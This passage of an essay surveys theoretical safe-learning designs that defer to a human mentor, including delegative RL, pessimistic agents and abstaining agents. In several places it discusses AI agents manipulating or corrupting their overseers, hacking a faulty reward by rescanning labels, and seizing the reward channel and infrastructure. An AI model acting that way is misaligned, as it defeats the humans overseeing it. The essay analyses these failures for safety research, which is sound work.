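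The pessimistic agent can treat the completed sequence as a single event. Describing twelve choices among ten buttons takes about 40 bits, so a world in which this sequence ends all reward starts with roughly a trillionth of the true world's prior probability. If the true world has prior probability one half, the agent must leave out less than about five parts in 10¹⁵ of its beliefs to keep the risk below 1 per cent. This is extreme pessimism, but it doesn't require anyone to have noticed the danger.

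Vetoing has advantages where people can recognise the danger. The overseers in the Atari experiments could block a forbidden move without being good at the game, and the agents could still find strategies that the overseers would never have thought of. In some tasks, recognising the right action is also much easier than finding it, as in Kosoy's example of a mentor who can't find a secret code but knows the right one when someone enters it. But somebody has to examine every action, and an agent that keeps trying moves will tend to find the harmful ones that its overseer lets through, as the Road Runner agent did.

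A critic put a harder case to Kosoy, in which an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has built a complicated gadget. The mentor doesn't realise that the gadget is a self-replicating robot that will turn all available matter into paperclips. A reviewer who doesn't understand the gadget might approve it. Kosoy answered that the mentor would not build something complicated without understanding it, so the agent could not build it either.

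I think this answer is right about the gadget, but a mentor who acts only on what they understand would also refuse to use a useful machine that nobody had explained to them. To fix this, Kosoy proposes that the mentor keep a diary and explain in it the reasoning behind any complicated plan before acting on it. The agent would then have to do the same, with explanations that the mentor could have written.

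### Taking the mentor somewhere unfamiliar

A mentor who acts sensibly when working alone may not do so after an AI has changed the surroundings. Another critic of Kosoy's design imagined an AI partway through building a nuclear reactor, whose mentor doesn't understand reactors. If the agent hands over control at this point, the mentor's good record in other situations is little help.

Kosoy's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the mentor is sane in every state, however unlikely the mentor would be to get there. Suppose a building has ten junctions, and the mentor takes the side door 10% of the time at each, so the mentor would take all ten side doors only once in ten billion trips. Because the mentor might take each door, the agent may go through all ten by itself and ask for help at the end. The theorem assumes the mentor's advice is as sound there as at the entrance.

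The diary is meant to help here too. Even if the agent behaved exactly as the mentor would have, the mentor wouldn't know what it had been planning. If the agent had written its plan in the diary, the mentor could in principle take over and continue. The critic replied that this was essentially transparency under another name. Kosoy agreed that it was a form of transparency, but thought delegation would produce it without a separate technique, since a mentor would not build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of reactors.

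This proposal has no supporting theorem, and Kosoy acknowledged that the diary is not a sufficient defence against manipulation. The agent could write down every argument for a plan that the mentor might have thought of and leave out every argument against it. She hoped to strengthen the defence with a method based on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides of a question for a human judge.

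Plaut and colleagues' theorem gives a partial answer that doesn't depend on explanations. It limits the gap between where the agent is likely to be and where the mentor would have been. In the frozen river example, that gap was at most 0.1 over 100 million days. On any given day, the agent therefore has at most a 10 per cent chance of being in a kind of situation that the mentor, acting alone, would never have reached by then. This guarantee depends on the strict form of local generalization that the theorem assumes.

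The pessimistic agent is also reluctant to enter new kinds of situations by itself. But as the coin-tossing example showed, it can take a series of ordinary steps after which an ordinary action by the mentor completes an event that would otherwise have been very unlikely.

### Mentors who make mistakes

Suppose a mentor makes a fatal mistake on one action in 10,000. Working alone for a million steps, the mentor would make an average of 100 fatal mistakes. An agent that asks 100,000 times is much safer, but it would still face an average of ten from the mentor alone. Its chance of avoiding all of them is about 1 in 22,000, so it is almost certain to fail. The proofs can't rule out these failures, because even a perfect learner depends on the mentor whenever it asks.

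Kosoy's agent can also routinely take a harmful action that the mentor takes only rarely. In a forum exchange, a reader asked her about a trap that the mentor enters with a probability of one in a billion. Because that probability isn't zero, the agent could take the action that leads into the trap every time. Kosoy assumes that the mentor never enters a trap, so this case violates her assumption, but human mentors make such mistakes much more often than one time in a billion.

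The other agents respond to a slip differently. If the mentor does something dangerous and by luck causes no harm, the pessimistic agent has a precedent and may later do the same. Plaut and colleagues' agent records the action as acceptable in similar situations, but takes it only if its learner also predicts that the mentor would. This second condition gives some protection, unless the learner permanently discards every policy that disagrees with the mentor, because it would then discard the right policy after a single slip.

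Kosoy suggests replacing the yes-or-no test with a limit on how far the agent's behaviour may depart from the mentor's. Suppose the agent may not make any course of events more than 1,000 times as likely as the mentor would. A disaster that the mentor causes with probability one in a million then has at most a one in a thousand chance under the agent. Kosoy describes the aim as an agent that acts as the mentor would on their best day. A tighter limit makes the agent safer but leaves it less room to improve on the mentor.

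### Mentors who lose their judgement

Someone, possibly the agent itself, could bribe, drug, deceive or persuade the mentor. In her 2017 post on merely sane mentors, Kosoy represents this by allowing "corrupt" states, in which neither the mentor nor the reward is reliable. *Improved Formalism for Corruption in DIRL* treats the same problem for agents that never see the reward, and allows any behaviour from the mentor in a corrupt state.

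She solves this by treating corruption as a trap. In each hypothesis, she replaces the corrupt states with a single state that gives no reward and that the agent can't leave, then runs the ordinary algorithm. The agent avoids corrupting its mentor for the same reason it avoids driving into a river. It doesn't have to detect corruption after the fact, which would be very difficult if the only evidence came from a mentor drugged into approving everything.

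The proof requires that an uncorrupted mentor never take an action that could lead to a corrupt state. A surgeon who agrees to a second consecutive night shift would not meet this requirement, which Kosoy called "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". She was particularly concerned that it assumes the mentor can already avoid every catastrophe. Her next post, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, relaxed the requirement for situations where a catastrophe is already impending.

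Corruption is also usually a matter of degree. People grow tired, come to trust a machine that has usually been right, or gradually change their minds about what they want. Kosoy acknowledged that a model with only corrupt and uncorrupt states is extremely simplified. Limiting how far the agent may depart from the mentor's behaviour could keep corruption slow, if the mentor acting alone would become corrupt only slowly.

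Plaut and colleagues' agent has no incentive to manipulate anybody, because it ignores reward and doesn't plan. It only predicts what the mentor would do. But if the mentor has a fixed habit of believing whatever a dishonest colleague says, the agent may learn that habit.

### When the reward is wrong

Three of the four agents try to maximise a reward, which may not measure what its designers wanted. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one because of a sensory error or a software bug. Such an agent may prefer a state where a faulty sensor reports the maximum reward, although the true reward there is small. Everitt and colleagues found that standard methods do badly, even under strong simplifying assumptions and when the agent tries to compensate for the error.

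Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 whenever its scanner reads a parcel's label at a customer's door. The mentor scans each label once, and occasionally again to be sure. Once Mentee has learned how the scanner works, it will stand at the first door and scan the same label all day, because its rule for asking doesn't depend on what it plans to do. Kosoy's agent may do the same, since the mentor might scan a label twice. If its designers classify repeated scanning as corruption, the agent is safe only with a mentor who never scans twice.

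The pessimistic agent has a better chance. There is a precedent for repeating a scan once, but not for a hundred repeats in a row, which a short program can recognise. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will therefore probably not be the first to do it. Plaut and colleagues' agent scans a label again only when it predicts that the mentor would. Because it ignores the reward, it cannot exploit a faulty one, but it also cannot use a sound one to outperform its mentor.

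Kosoy argues that an agent that tampers with its reward can be seen as not knowing which states are corrupt, and that delegation solves this problem. Her critic thought this wasn't much progress if the guarantee required the mentor to avoid everywhere that tampering could occur. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* avoids the faulty reward signal by letting only the mentor see the reward, but it then needs a mentor whose choices reliably show which actions are better.

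Cohen and Hutter's informal argument about an agent that seizes the keyboard on which its operator types rewards also applies here. They take the possibility of such tampering seriously because making it last might require control of all existing infrastructure. They think a pessimist should demand more rigour from the argument's reassuring half than from its worrying half.

### When no mentor is available

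All four designs fail if nobody is there to answer. Liaw and Plaut replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing. Their agent either abstains and earns 0, or commits and risks a loss that can grow with the input's distance from a familiar point. They cap the gains but not the losses because a single error can do unlimited harm, while benefits usually level off.

A short calculation proves the first of their two impossibility theorems, that the agent must take distance into account. Suppose committing earns 1 − L × distance, where L is the fastest rate at which the reward may change. An agent that commits on its first step, whatever the input, has an expected loss of at least L times the average distance, minus 1. If the average distance is infinite, so is the expected loss. This can happen even when most inputs are familiar. In the standard Cauchy distribution, which has a bell-shaped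 curve with heavy tails, half of all inputs lie within 1 of the centre, but the average distance is infinite. Waiting a fixed number of steps before the first attempt doesn't help, nor does attempting with some fixed probability.

The second theorem covers runs in which every input is far away, as in the earlier example with 1,000 steps. Liaw and Plaut conclude that the agent must abstain throughout such runs.

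Their algorithm is for the cases in between. For a run of T steps, the trusted region around the familiar point has a radius equal to the natural logarithm of T, and the algorithm divides it into small bins. Outside the region it always abstains. Inside, it commits unless

average reward observed in the bin + margin for noise + margin for variation within the bin < 0

Once this condition holds, even a generous reading of the evidence makes committing harmful there, and the agent abstains in that bin for good.

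For a million steps and inputs that are single numbers, the radius is 13.8 and the bins are 0.01 wide, so there are about 2,760 of them. Suppose L is 1, the noise in each reward has a variance of 1, and a constant in the margin has a standard value. The agent then typically stops committing in a bin after about five attempts if the average reward for committing there is −5, about 115 if it is −1, and about 14,000 if it is −0.1. It therefore quickly abandons the bins where committing does serious harm, and makes most of its mistakes where committing does little. No single mistake can lose more than about 14, because the reward is positive at the familiar point and falls by at most 1 per unit of distance.

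The expected regret has two parts. Leaving out constants, the first is T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) for inputs with n numbers. The second is the expected number of inputs outside the trusted region, on each of which the agent may miss a reward of up to 1. Both parts grow more slowly than T for any fixed distribution of inputs. But with one number per input, the first part is about 1.9 million after a million steps, which is more than an agent could lose by always abstaining. It becomes smaller than that possible loss only after about 24 million steps. The second part is negligible for a normal distribution, but with standard Cauchy inputs about 5 per cent of a million inputs fall outside the region, and this share declines very slowly as runs get longer.

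Liaw and Plaut tested the algorithm for up to 500,000 steps on artificial inputs drawn from either a normal or a Cauchy distribution. Committing earned either 1 everywhere or 1 minus the distance. They compared the algorithm with always committing, always abstaining, and a standard bandit algorithm that explores without regard to distance, and ran each method ten times.

When committing always earned 1, both learning algorithms did well and constant abstention did worst. When the reward fell with distance, the standard algorithm still did well on normal inputs, because dangerous ones were rare. On Cauchy inputs, the cautious algorithm learned where to commit, but the standard algorithm did terribly because the extreme inputs were so far from the centre. Among 500,000 standard Cauchy inputs, the farthest is typically around 300,000 from the centre, and committing on that one input loses about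 twice as much as a perfect agent could earn in the entire run.

Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that these simulations are illustrations. The inputs were single numbers, and the standard algorithm was not designed for unbounded losses. They had planned to include another algorithm that takes risk into account but found none that would allow a fair comparison. Their algorithm must also be given the amount of noise, the length of the run and L. Its guarantee assumes that inputs keep coming from the same distribution, so it does not cover a robot that learns in summer and then works in winter.

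This agent may risk a larger single loss in a longer run, because its trusted region extends to 20.7 instead of 13.8 over a billion steps. Kosoy's agent and Plaut and colleagues' agent instead become more careful as the horizon grows, because they would lose more in a trap. Liaw and Plaut concede that any loss in their model stops being catastrophic if the run is long enough. This makes sense for money, but no number of later successes makes up for a patient's death.

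### When doing nothing is dangerous

Liaw and Plaut's guarantee depends on abstaining always being safe. But a car on a motorway may meet an unfamiliar obstacle when both driving on and stopping in its lane would be dangerous. If the possible loss from either option is unlimited and the agent can't test either safely, it faces the two-world problem again.

A mentor doesn't entirely remove this difficulty. In all four designs, the mentor's action takes effect on the same step as the query, so asking takes no time. A real agent has to do something while it waits, usually abstain for a few seconds or minutes. If the patient is bleeding or the ice is cracking, the wait can be fatal even when the mentor's advice would have been perfect.

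Designers can sometimes make it safe for an agent to wait for its mentor. A car could slow down before it enters an unfamiliar stretch of road and stay where it can reach the hard shoulder. But its designers would have to know beforehand where stopping is safe, and the car would have to detect the unfamiliar stretch while it still had room to stop.
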